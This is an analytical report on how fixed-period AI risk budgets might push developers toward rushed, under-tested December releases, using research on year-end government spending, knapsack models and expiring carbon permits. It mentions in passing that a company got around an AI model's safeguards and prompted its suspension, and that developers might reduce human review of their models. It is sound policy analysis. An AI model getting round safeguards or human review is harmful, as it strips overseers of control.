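# Year-end spending surges and the risk of rushed AI releases under fixed-period risk budgets

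## What a fixed-period AI risk budget would be

An AI risk budget is a cap on the total estimated probability of catastrophe that a developer may cause over a stated period. Catastrophe means something like human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Assessors estimate the probability by studying the developer's models and safeguards. If the period has fixed start and end dates, and any unused part of the budget lapses on the last day, the budget has the same form as a government department's annual budget.

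A fixed-period budget is meant to limit risk, but it could encourage a developer to release a model too early. Suppose a developer may cause at most a 1 percent chance of catastrophe during 2027. By the last week of December it has used 0.7 percent, and the remaining 0.3 percent expires at the end of the year. It also has a new model whose testing is unfinished. Outside assessors put the risk of releasing the model now at 0.25 percent, and they expect six more weeks of testing and repairs to reduce it to 0.1 percent. Waiting is clearly better for everyone else, but the developer has a reason to release now, at two and a half times the risk. A release this week would use allowance that is about to expire and leave the whole 2028 budget for other models, while a release in February would use part of the 2028 budget.

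Government agencies also have fixed-period budgets for money, and they spend heavily in the last weeks of the fiscal year on purchases that tend to be worse than those made earlier in the year. It is harder to say whether AI developers would treat a risk budget the same way. As of December 2026, no government or company is known to have run a fixed-period AI risk budget, so all the evidence is indirect.

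### Terms

The examples in this table all concern the developer above and its 1 percent for 2027.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk budget | A cap on the total estimated probability of catastrophe that a developer may cause over a stated period | At most 1 percent during 2027 |
| Allowance | The amount of risk the developer may still use in the current period | 0.3 percent in late December |
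| Fixed window | A budget period with set start and end dates | January 1 to December 31, 2027 |
| Rolling window | A period that always covers the most recent stretch of time, so it has no shared end date | On any given day, the past 365 days must add up to no more than 1 percent |
| Expiry | The rule that allowance unused at the end of a window lapses | The 0.3 percent disappears at midnight on December 31 |
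| Reset | The moment a new window opens with a full allowance | On January 1, 2028 the developer has 1 percent again |
| Carry-over | The right to use some or all unused allowance in the next window | Half of the 0.3 percent moves forward, and 2028 opens with 1.15 percent |
| Hazard ceiling | A limit on the rate of risk that applies at every moment, so nothing can be saved up | The rate may never exceed 0.083 percent a month, however quiet the autumn was |
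| End-of-window surge | A rise in spending or releases shortly before a window closes | Three models go out in the last ten days of December |
| Price of risk | The value a developer gives up later by using one unit of allowance now (economists call it the shadow price) | Using 0.1 percent in March rules out a release in October, and the profit on that release is the price |
| Release bar | The lowest value at which a developer still finds a release worth its use of allowance | In March the developer holds back a minor upgrade and saves the allowance for a flagship model |

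The assessors would also have to decide when to charge a release's risk to the budget, because a model can do harm for as long as people use it. If they charge the whole estimated risk on the day of release, the developer in the example uses 0.25 percent of its 2027 budget that day. If they charge the risk day by day as it accrues, a model released on December 30 uses almost none of the 2027 budget and draws on the 2028 budget for the rest. The expiring 0.3 percent is then of little help to the developer, which removes most of the reason to hurry. The concern about rushed December releases therefore applies to budgets that charge risk up front. It also applies to dangers that arrive all at once, as the danger from training a much more capable model might.

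### What has been proposed

The clearest proposal for a limit per period comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and policy ideas about advanced AI. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" the automated development of AI. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed four ways the government could start at home. Three of these were to order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, to set minimum shares of computing power (for example, 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish), and to bar companies from automating AI research with any model that finished training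 less than, say, nine months ago.

Lifland and colleagues regard all three as imperfect proxies for risk, which is what a regulator wants to reduce. Their fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company is creating, and the government would cap it, for example by requiring that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". They call this their best guess at the ideal regime and argue that it would give companies a reason to agree on algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, since the switch would lower everyone's risk figure. Companies could also advance capabilities whenever they had a strong safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe), and then use the more capable models for safety research.

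Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs more preparation than the other three and may be hard to run competently, and that a malicious or inept government could more easily abuse or botch it because risk assessment is subjective. They drew up the whole list in about a week, to start a discussion. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and the sentence containing it doesn't specify whether the month is a calendar month or what happens to risk a company has not used.

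Risk tolerance, an older idea from risk management, can also include a time period. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want each AI developer to state a level of risk that it commits not to exceed, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. Their template is a less than X percent chance per year of $Y million in economic damage. For harms that are hard to price, they would instead state the probability of a described event, such as a chance of at most 10 percent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should in principle set the figure, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Its limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

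The phrase "risk budget" can mislead because it also refers to budgets that do not renew on a schedule. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a budget among the datasets, hardware and models inside one AI system, with no time period involved. *Risk Contracts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong from about 2016, concerns a budget that each person would receive once (10^-15 was the suggested amount) and could only spend down. Because that budget would never reset, it would create no year-end deadline for spending it.

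### What 1 percent a month adds up to

If a developer used its full 1 percent every month, its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.99 in any one month and 0.99^12, or about 0.886, over twelve months, which makes the yearly risk 11.4 percent. Adding the monthly risks gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a later month's risk only counts if no catastrophe has already happened. Over five years, the risk would be 45 percent. To keep the yearly risk to 1 percent, a regulator would have to set the monthly limit at about 0.084 percent.

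The example limit also applies to each company separately, so three companies that each used all of it would together create a risk of about 30 percent a year, if their risks are independent.

These numbers are startlingly high for a safety rule, and they make sense only in comparison with the risk the AI Futures Project expects without one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) describes the project's worked example, in which an unregulated 18-month sprint takes the industry from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A limit of 1 percent a month would allow a total risk of 16.5 percent over the same 18 months for one company, and about 42 percent for three companies combined. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger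 are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. For anyone who accepts those estimates, a limit that permits 11 percent a year for each company would barely constrain development.

### A ceiling or a total

"Less than 1 percent per month" has two readings, and the December problem exists under only one of them.

On one reading, "per month" is a unit, like "per hour" in a speed limit. A driver who has sat in traffic for half an hour may not do double the limit for the next half hour to make up for it. Write λ(t) for the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The rule is then

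λ(t) ≤ 0.01 per month, at every moment t.

This is a hazard ceiling, and it is how Gan models the proposal, in contrast to what he calls a "cumulative-hazard budget". On that other reading the month is a container. The developer may run the rate up and down as it likes, provided that the hazard it accumulates between the first and the last day of the month stays within the limit:

∫ λ(t) dt ≤ 0.01, taken over the whole month.

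In a 30-day month, the ceiling allows about 0.033 percent a day. A developer that spends the first 27 days at a quarter of that rate has used 0.225 percent. Under the ceiling, it may add at most 0.1 percent in the last three days. Under the total, it may use all of the remaining 0.775 percent, or about 0.26 percent a day, which is nearly eight times the ceiling. Any developer that respects the ceiling also stays within the total, but the total alone lets a developer save up its allowance and rush at the end of the month.

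The length of the window determines how much risk a developer can save for its last days. Twelve monthly budgets of 1 percent allow the same risk over a year as one annual budget of 11.4 percent. But under the annual budget, a developer could in principle save all 11.4 percent for the last week of December, while monthly budgets would limit it to 1 percent at the end of each month.

The AI Futures Project's sentence supports either reading. Campos and colleagues seem to favour a ceiling, since their framework aims to keep risk below unacceptable levels "at all times". The aviation limit is also most naturally a ceiling, because an airline does not build up credit with uneventful flights. So is the limit for British nuclear power. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year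 is "unacceptable" there. But a rule that legislators intend as a ceiling could easily become a total once an agency has to apply it, because nobody can measure a developer's hazard rate directly. Assessors would probably visit at intervals, add up the risk from what the company had done since the last visit and compare the sum with the limit, which would make the limit a budget for that interval.

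### What companies and governments do now

Companies currently make these decisions mostly by capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical case, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It based that conclusion on expert judgment and a few days of test results.

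Anthropic relies more on reporting. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 provides for Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety work and external review. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the version that introduced the reports, notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Risk Reports are probably the closest thing available to the accounts a risk budget would need.

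In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found none that expressed its risk tolerance numerically, as a product of severity and probability. Some specified only one of the two. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability of such harm that it would accept. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also describe a reliance on capability as a proxy for risk.

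There was a case for leaving the number out. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better in principle than capability thresholds, but judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A budget would strengthen that incentive, because a company could use any reduction in one model's estimate to make room for another model.

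The law mostly relies on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework, and California's SB 53 makes large developers publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), three US states had laws on these frameworks by August 2026, and the federal government was regularly holding back new models on criteria it had not specified. Federal review before release is formally voluntary, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes an export control order of June 12 that in effect suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials.

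None of the published rules adds up risk across a developer's releases, so no developer has a risk budget to use up by a certain date. One proposal would require each frontier model to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and would give CAISI a deadline for each evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

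## Why an allowance that expires is spent late and on worse things

No risk budget is in force anywhere, so the closest guide to how a developer would treat one is economic research on money that expires. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, give what they believe is the first economic analysis of the problem. Their analysis centres on a small model of a government agency that must spend its budget by the end of the year or return what is left.

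### An agency with two half-years

On the first day of the year, Congress gives the agency a budget B. The year has two six-month periods. At the start of each, the agency learns how useful spending will be in that period and then decides how much to spend. Spending x₁ in the first period yields a benefit of α₁v(x₁), where α₁ measures how pressing the period's needs are. Before the period starts, the agency knows only the odds of each value of α₁, which an influenza outbreak or a change in military strategy could raise. The function v increases with spending, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Liebman and Mahoney offer two reasons for this. An agency with a fixed staff of contracting specialists has less time for each contract when it has more contracts, and an agency that ranks its projects will pay for the best ones first.

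Once it knows α₁, the agency chooses its spending to

maximise α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ B,

where E means the average over everything the second period might bring. Money left after the second period goes back to the Treasury and does the agency no good.

Suppose, as an illustration that does not come from the paper, that an agency has a budget of $100 million for the year. In an ordinary half-year, the first dollar buys $2 of benefit and each further dollar buys slightly less, down to 40 cents for the last of the $100 million. Each half-year is equally likely to be bad, which cuts all those benefits by half, or good, which raises them by half. After a bad first half, the agency should have spent only $25 million and kept $75 million for the second. After a good one, it should have spent $65 million and kept $35 million. On average, it spends $45 million in the first half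 and $55 million in the second.

The tilt arises because the agency compares this half-year with the next, and a bad start changes that comparison more than a good one does. Halving a value is a larger proportional change than raising it by half. So the agency spends $25 million less than an even split after a bad start, but only $15 million more after a good one.

Liebman and Mahoney's first proposition is the general result that expected spending is strictly higher in the second period. If α₁ takes its average value, the two periods look the same and the agency spends B/2 in each. If the graph of first-period spending against α₁ bends downward, average first-period spending is less than the B/2 spent at the average α₁ (Jensen's inequality). Liebman and Mahoney assume this bend, then show that several common forms of v produce it and give a condition under which others do. The result should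 hold widely, but diminishing returns alone don't guarantee it.

Their second proposition is that a dollar produces less benefit in the second period. In the example, the agency gets about $1.85 of benefit per dollar in the first half and $1.50 in the second. It has more to spend in the second half, so it funds less valuable projects. The amount also varies between $35 million and $75 million, depending on how much is left from the first half. Because returns diminish, this variation makes the average benefit lower than if the agency had the same average amount to spend every time.

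The agency always spends its whole budget. Liebman and Mahoney describe the opportunity cost of money that is about to expire as "effectively zero", meaning that the agency gives up nothing by spending it. They call spending wasteful when the last dollar brings less benefit than the public gives up by providing it, or αv′(x) < λ, where v′(x) is the extra benefit from one more dollar and λ is the social cost of a dollar. In the example, an agency that has two bad half-years in a row finishes by spending dollars that buy 40 cents of benefit each. This is sensible from the agency's point of view. In this model, the agency and Congress agree on what every purchase is worth, but only Congress counts what the money could have done elsewhere.

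A split of 45 to 55 is only a mild surge. In an online appendix, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) describe a more realistic version with twelve months, which they tuned to match the year-end surge and the drop in quality in US federal contracts. Spending in this version stays almost flat for most of the year and then jumps in the last month. They fitted the size of the jump but not the pattern of the earlier months, so the flat stretch is some evidence that the model works, though not a very demanding test. They needed data on quality as well as spending because the same surge could come from large swings in need with mildly diminishing returns, or from small swings with steeply diminishing ones. For the same reason, a regulator who only counted the models released each December could not tell how bad the late ones were.

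### Four quarters and two releases

To apply this to risk, suppose a developer has one candidate release per quarter. Its value to the developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the developer learns the value only when the model is ready. Each release uses half of the year's allowance, so the developer can release at most two of the four candidates. It can't go back to a candidate it has passed over.

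This is a simple case of a problem that operations researchers have studied for decades. In *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Deadlines*, objects of random weight and reward arrive one at a time until a deadline, and the owner of a knapsack with limited room must accept or refuse each one. *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Random Sized Items* shows, for a closely related version, that the best policy is to accept any object above a threshold value and refuse the rest. The threshold corresponds to a developer's release bar.

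Backward induction finds the bar by solving the last decision first. The method is old. According to *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026), the mathematician Arthur Cayley posed the first problem of this kind, about drawing lottery tickets from an urn, and solved it this way.

In the fourth quarter, a developer with half its allowance left should release anything it has, because the allowance is about to lapse. The minimum value that justifies a release is then 0, and the average release is worth 50.

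In the third quarter, a developer with half its allowance left expects 50 if it waits, so its bar for releasing now is 50. Half the time the candidate clears that bar and is worth an average of 75. The other half of the time the developer waits and gets an average of 50. Its position is therefore worth 62.5. A developer with its whole allowance left in the third quarter can release every candidate still to come, so its bar is already 0 and its position is worth 100.

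In the second quarter, a developer with one half left has a bar of 62.5, the value of waiting. A developer with both halves has a bar of 37.5, because using one would reduce the value of its position from 100 to 62.5. By the same arithmetic, at the start of the second quarter, one half is worth about 69.5 and both are worth about 119.5. The difference, 50, is the bar in the first quarter.

| Quarter | Bar with the full allowance left | Bar with half left | Chance of a release | Average value of a release |
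|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | – | 50% | 75 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | 50% | 73 |
| Third | 0 | 50 | 50% | 66 |
| Fourth | – | 0 | 50% | 50 |

The bar is also the value of keeping half the year's allowance for later. That value can rise during the year, as it does from 50 to 62.5 if the developer makes a release in the first quarter. But as long as the remaining allowance stays the same, the value falls each quarter, and it always ends at zero. A release in the fourth quarter carries as much risk as one in the first but is worth a third less.

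The developer uses both halves of its allowance every year. If it kept its bar at 50 all year, it would see fewer than two good enough candidates in 5 years out of 16, and would let some of the allowance lapse. It would average 1.625 releases a year instead of 2, worth 75 each. Lowering the bar as the deadline approaches adds 0.375 of a release on average and raises the year's total value from about 122 to 132, a gain of about 27 per extra release. If the risk to the public from using half the allowance counts as a loss of 50 on the same scale, those extra releases are wasteful in Liebman and Mahoney's sense, because the loss exceeds the gain.

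How much the bar moves depends on how many releases there are. Gallego and van Ryzin (1994), in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons*, studied firms with a fixed stock that is worthless after a certain date, such as seats on a flight. The best price depends on the remaining stock and time, much as the release bar does. But they proved that when a firm expects to make many sales, one fixed price for the whole period is almost as good, because random variation in demand averages out. Similarly, with 400 small candidates a year and room for 200, a constant bar of 50 would leave only about 2 percent of the allowance unused, compared with 19 percent in the four-quarter example. Frontier developers are probably closer to the four-quarter example, because they make few major releases and a single release could use a large share of a year's risk.

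Even with many releases, the bar would move if one piece of news changed the value of all of them together. Gallego and van Ryzin's result depends on the firm knowing its demand in advance. For example, a developer that saved allowance all spring for a breakthrough that never came would still have a lot to use up in the autumn.

### What turns worse releases into a surge

In the four-quarter example, releases get worse, but the chance of one each quarter stays at 50 percent. Two assumptions prevent a surge, and neither is very realistic.

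In practice, a developer can usually hold a model back and release it later, whereas the first assumption was that a model it passes over is gone for good. Suppose the developer immediately releases anything worth more than 50, keeps the weaker candidates in reserve, and uses any allowance left in the fourth quarter on the best models it has. It then averages 0.5 releases in each of the first two quarters, 0.375 in the third and 0.625 in the fourth. Releases in the first three quarters are still worth 75 on average, while those in the fourth are worth 52. The models held in reserve cause the fourth-quarter surge, and they lower its average quality because they weren't good enough to release earlier.

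A surge is not necessarily a bad sign, though. If the developer lost nothing by holding a model back, it would do best to wait until the fourth quarter each year and release the best two of its four models. The releases would all come at once, but they would be worth 70 on average, more than the third-quarter releases in the table. This case is unlikely for AI, because a model loses value quickly as rivals release their own.

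The second assumption is that releases come in only one size. An agency can spend its last $40,000 on office chairs, and the agency in Liebman and Mahoney's model can spend any amount, which is why its spending rises in the second half even though its needs don't. A developer can also use small amounts of risk at short notice. It might give more customers access to a restricted capability, relax a safeguard that annoys users, or let its own models run longer without human review. If assessors charged these changes to the budget, a developer could use up its remaining allowance on them, as an agency does on office chairs. A December surge of such changes would probably be more likely than the release of three flagship models in a week.

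### Testing that no longer pays

A low bar for release lets worse models through. Expiry also gives the developer a reason to release a given model in a more dangerous state, and this effect matters more for safety.

For most of the year, a risk budget rewards careful work, because a safer release leaves more allowance for other releases. The developer from the introduction could release its model now at 0.25 percent or in six weeks at 0.1 percent. Suppose 0.1 percent of allowance is normally worth $100 million in later releases, and a six-week delay costs $60 million in sales.

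| | Release now | Test for six more weeks |
|---|---|---|
| In March | Uses 0.25 percent, worth $250 million | Loses $60 million in sales and uses 0.1 percent, worth $100 million: $160 million in all |
| In the last week of December, with 0.3 percent about to lapse | Uses allowance that is now worth nothing: $0 | Loses $60 million in sales and uses 0.1 percent of next year's budget, worth $100 million: $160 million in all |

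The developer saves $90 million by testing in March, but $160 million by not testing in December. The model, the tests and the danger to everyone else are the same in both months, and only the price of risk has changed. The developer would still have other reasons to test, such as legal liability, its reputation and its staff's wish not to cause a catastrophe, and those might be enough. But a developer has those reasons without any budget, and a regulator who sets up a budget presumably thinks they need reinforcing.

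Expiring permits also lost almost all their value in the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007. Companies needed an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and they could not keep leftover allowances for use in 2008. An allowance cost about 30 euros in the spring of 2006 and, according to the French research institute Ifri, under 20 cents by 2007. Ifri points to leaks suggesting that several countries had more allowances than emissions. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (Alberola and Chevallier, 2007) argues that the ban on carrying allowances forward also contributed, and that prices no longer reflected the cost of cutting emissions. The two explanations are compatible, because a surplus makes allowances worthless only if nobody can use them later. At 20 cents a tonne, a company gained almost nothing from a cut in emissions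 that would have paid for itself at 30 euros. An AI developer whose risk allowance was about to expire would have as little reason to pay for more testing.

A developer might find a way around the deadline that does less harm than rushing a launch. Liebman and Mahoney mention that agencies sometimes "park" expiring money in contracts that they can repurpose later, although their model assumes they can't. Similarly, if assessors counted a release's risk against the allowance on the day they approved it, a developer could get approval in December, using up the old allowance, and keep testing until the launch in February. Counting the risk on the day of launch would prevent this, but would bring back the pressure to launch early.

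### When unused allowance shrinks the next budget

Both effects so far assume that what the developer does this year won't affect next year's budget. In practice, Congress may take unspent money as a sign that an agency needs less, and give it less the following year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Liebman and Mahoney say that it may strengthen an agency's incentive to spend everything, especially where this year's spending is the official starting point for next year's budget. They leave it out of their model. In the model, Congress can learn from the timing of an agency's spending whether the first half of the year was better or worse than usual, but not how valuable the agency's work is overall, which determines the size of its budget.

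With a ratchet, the release bar can drop below zero. Suppose a developer in the four-quarter example loses half of next year's allowance if it leaves half of this year's unused. A year with the full allowance is worth 132 to the developer, and a year with half of it is worth about 74. In the last quarter, the developer would therefore do better to release a model at a loss of up to about 58 than to release nothing.

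A ratchet, where underuse leads to a lower limit, is easier to imagine for risk than for money. Few people want a government department to shrink for its own sake, but a risk budget exists to keep risk low, and a regulator who saw a company manage comfortably on 0.4 percent would have a good argument for lowering the limit from 1 percent. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government could set the limit at the level of risk the United States could achieve by acting alone, and adjust it as evidence comes in about what China does. Under that rule, a year of low risk would also be evidence that a lower level was achievable, and companies would know it. The regulator could promise never to tighten the limit in response to underuse, but it would then have to ignore some of its best information about how much risk is necessary.

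### Two budgets in two days

A fixed window also allows a developer to use two allowances back to back. If it uses 1 percent on December 31 and another 1 percent on January 1, it complies with the rules in both years. The chance of getting through both days without a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the total risk is 1.99 percent. Three companies that did the same would create a combined risk of about 5.9 percent, if their risks were independent.

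The developer has stayed within the limit in each calendar year, yet a 365-day period that includes both dates contains almost twice the risk that the limit seems to allow. A developer could not do this every year, because after using its 2028 allowance on January 1 it would have none left until 2029. Over two years the total is 1.99 percent however the developer spreads it. But the public loses the time between the two risks. If a developer releases one model in June and the next the following June, it has a year to see how the first behaves, and the regulator has a year to step in. If the releases are on consecutive days, neither the developer nor the regulator can learn anything from the first in time to affect the second.

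A developer has less incentive to spend a new allowance at once than to use up one that is about to lapse. The old allowance is worth nothing to the developer on December 31, while an unused new one is worth more on January 1 than at any later point in the year. In the four-quarter example, a developer with a fresh budget has a bar of 50. To use the whole budget on January 1, it would need several good models ready that day, perhaps because it had run out of allowance in the autumn and held them back. A December surge followed by a January one is therefore more likely across an industry than within one company, with some developers using up the old budget in the last days of December and others, which ran out earlier, releasing the models they have saved as soon as the new budget opens.

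### If the total is capped, why does the timing matter?

A supporter of fixed windows could accept everything above and still not be worried, because the regulator decided that a risk of 1 percent a year was tolerable. A developer that uses 0.7 percent by Christmas and 0.3 percent in the last week has caused a 1 percent risk, as the rules allow. If its December releases are less valuable than its spring ones, that is mostly the developer's loss. If it skips six weeks of testing, the model is counted at 0.25 percent instead of 0.1 percent, so the extra danger is already included in the budget. An agency that spends badly costs taxpayers money, but a developer that uses its risk allowance badly still can't cause more risk than the public agreed to.

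One objection to expiry is that it turns a maximum into a target. In the four-quarter example, a developer with a constant bar of 50 uses on average 81 percent of its allowance, and one that lowers its bar to meet the deadline uses all of it. On a 1 percent annual budget, the first uses 0.81 percent a year and the second uses 1 percent. The difference matters if the regulator chose 1 percent as an outer limit and hoped that companies would stay below it, which is how people normally think of limits in aviation. It matters less if the regulator meant 1 percent as the acceptable amount, because then it should have expected companies to use it. It is also unclear whether other rules would do much better, since developers who could keep their unused allowance would presumably use it in a later year.

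The public also gets less for the risk it bears. A developer that could both save allowance and borrow it from future years could keep its bar at 50 permanently. It would average two releases a year worth 75 each, for a total of 150. The developer with the expiring allowance also makes two releases a year, at the same risk, but gets 132, which is 12 percent less. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of expiry, because some of the difference comes from being able to borrow. The figures also measure value to the developer. Liebman and Mahoney can assume that an agency and Congress want the same things, but a profitable model may do the public little good, so the public's loss could be larger or smaller than 12 percent.

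Neither answer shows that the public would face more danger than the limit allows. That would require the risk estimates to be wrong, which is the weakest point in the defence because the cap applies to estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues advised against relying mainly on risk thresholds for this reason. Lifland and colleagues, who favour a risk limit, admit that it would depend on third parties producing accurate numbers. They cite a risk assessment by METR, which evaluates frontier models, as an existing example of outside review, but note that it contains no quantitative estimates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly complains that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules lists severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits as obligations but leaves out the earlier steps they depend on.

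Near the end of a budget period, errors in risk estimates would not cancel out, because a developer can release only models whose estimated risk fits the remaining allowance. Suppose a developer has used 0.7 percent of a 1 percent annual allowance and has a model whose true risk is 0.4 percent. A careful assessment would put the risk at about 0.4 percent, and the developer could not release the model. A hurried assessment is equally likely to give 0.2 or 0.6 percent. Those estimates average out to the true risk, but the developer can release the model only if the estimate is too low. It would then record 0.9 percent for the year, when the true total is 1.1 percent. Released models therefore tend to be the ones whose risk the assessors underestimated, and rougher estimates make this worse. This can happen at any time of year, but the problem is worst when the remaining allowance is small and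 the assessors are in a hurry.

The assessors would probably be in a hurry, because every developer's window would close on the same night. If they can examine two models properly in a month and six arrive in December, they must either turn some away or spend a third of the usual time on each. Liebman and Mahoney's contracting specialists are in the same position, which is one reason spending has diminishing returns in their model. The assessors would also be under more pressure to say yes. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to push assessors towards low estimates whatever the rules are. A company that gets an unwelcome estimate in July can do more work and come back in August with its allowance intact, but a company that gets the same estimate on December 30 would lose the allowance.

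It can be wise to take risks late, which partly favours the defender of fixed windows. A developer that holds back in the spring because it expects to be better at safety by the autumn is doing what one would want. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. When he fits the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a developer that put off a dangerous step for six months would face about 40 percent less risk when it took it. These numbers follow from the project's guesses, and nobody has measured the real ones. Under one of his policies, a developer devotes a whole year's computing power to safety research before any further development, and all spare computing power to it afterwards. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with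 75 percent at full speed.

An allowance that expires on December 31 gives a developer reason to wait for better safety methods during the year, but the developer loses whatever is left if it waits one more month. Waiting also has a downside in Gan's model, because AI models already in use keep creating risk in the meantime, but that downside doesn't jump at the end of the year. The last week of December is therefore an arbitrary time to stop waiting if the new model would be safer in February.

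The defence therefore succeeds if assessors are about as accurate in the last week of the year as in any other. If they aren't, a fixed window could push true risk over the cap even though everyone has complied according to the accounts.

### When December would be quiet

The model also predicts years without any rush, because a developer that has used its whole allowance by the autumn has to wait in December. In the four-quarter example, the developer reaches the fourth quarter with no allowance left half the time, and otherwise with half of it left. An industry with several developers would probably have some in each position.

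Competition makes a developer more likely to use up its allowance early. The agency in Liebman and Mahoney's two-period model has no rivals and loses nothing by spending in the second half instead of the first. A developer that expects a competitor to match its AI model within three months loses most of the value of a release by waiting, so it will release as soon as it can and save little of its allowance. Strong competition might therefore move the rush to January and prevent a year-end surge altogether.

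Spending bunches at the end partly because of uncertainty. If the agency knew from the start that both half-years would be the same, it would spend half its budget in each. Similarly, a developer with firm plans for the year would not need a reserve. AI companies seem to need one, because they often can't tell how capable a model will be until they have trained it.

A developer might also have no model ready to release when its allowance is about to expire, because training a frontier model takes months. But it knows the expiry date in advance and could plan its training to finish in time. It could also use the allowance on smaller risks that need little preparation. Liebman and Mahoney point out that a deadline can help organisations that tend to procrastinate, by pushing them to finish projects that would otherwise languish, but few AI developers, if any, seem to need that push.

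Finally, the cap may be far above what the developer could use. If the developer in the example had room for four releases a year, its bar would be 0 all year. It would release everything, and the average value would be 50 in every quarter. There would be no year-end surge because the budget would never limit its releases.

This last case may apply to the AI Futures Project's proposal in its early months. Lifland and colleagues' figure of roughly 1 percent a month is an average over the whole period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. They expect the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones, and would set the monthly maximum above the average to leave room for the later ones. If the limit were a monthly total, companies would at first have far more allowance than they needed, so its expiry would have little effect. Expiry would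 begin to matter only once the models were dangerous enough for companies to need most of the allowance.

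## Year-end spending in government: how large the surge is and how good the purchases are

In theory, an agency with an expiring budget spends more, and less well, towards the end of the year. The US federal fiscal year ends on September 30. Liebman and Mahoney tested both predictions on almost every unclassified federal contract from 2004 to 2009, a total of 14.6 million contracts worth $2.6 trillion.

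The last week of the fiscal year took 8.7 percent of the year's spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. If agencies had spent evenly, it would have taken 1.9 percent. Its share ranged from 6.5 to 11.5 percent between years. September as a whole took 16.5 percent, so more than half of the month's spending came in its last seven days. Last-week contracts made up only 3.5 percent of the year's contracts by number, so they were worth, on average, more than two and a half times as much as contracts from earlier in the year.

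These figures apply only to what the government buys from private suppliers, which was about 15 percent of federal spending in 2009. Most other spending can't surge at the end of the year. Benefit programmes and interest on the debt don't depend on annual budgets, and an agency that hires staff in September to use up its money has to keep paying them from the next year's budget.

### What agencies buy in the last week

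The surge appeared in every major agency. The Department of Transportation had the lowest last-week share, at 3.6 percent, and the State Department's was 20.4 percent. The share varied even more by type of purchase.

| Purchase | Share of the year's spending in the last week |
|---|---|
| Construction of structures and facilities | 28.6% |
| Household and commercial furnishings | 20.7% |
| Maintenance and repair of buildings | 20.1% |
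| Computer equipment | 14.9% |
| Professional and management support | 9.9% |
| Research and development | 5.3% |
| Guided missiles | 3.5% |
| Ships | 2.1% |
| Medical services | 1.7% |
| Fuels and lubricants | 0.7% |

A legal rule explains much of this pattern. Agencies may use a year's money only for the genuine needs of that year, so an agency can't order petrol on September 27 for monthly delivery over the following year. But a building always needs some repair, and the agency can choose when to pay for it.

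Ships and missiles are probably the closest thing in the table to a frontier AI model, since all three take years of planning, and spending on them hardly surges at year-end. That is only weakly reassuring, because Congress often gives weapons programmes money that can be spent over more than one year, so they don't face the same deadline. Construction also takes a lot of preparation, yet it has the largest surge in the table. Liebman and Mahoney note that large contracts generally need weeks or months of lead time, and that agencies can prepare them in case money is left over.

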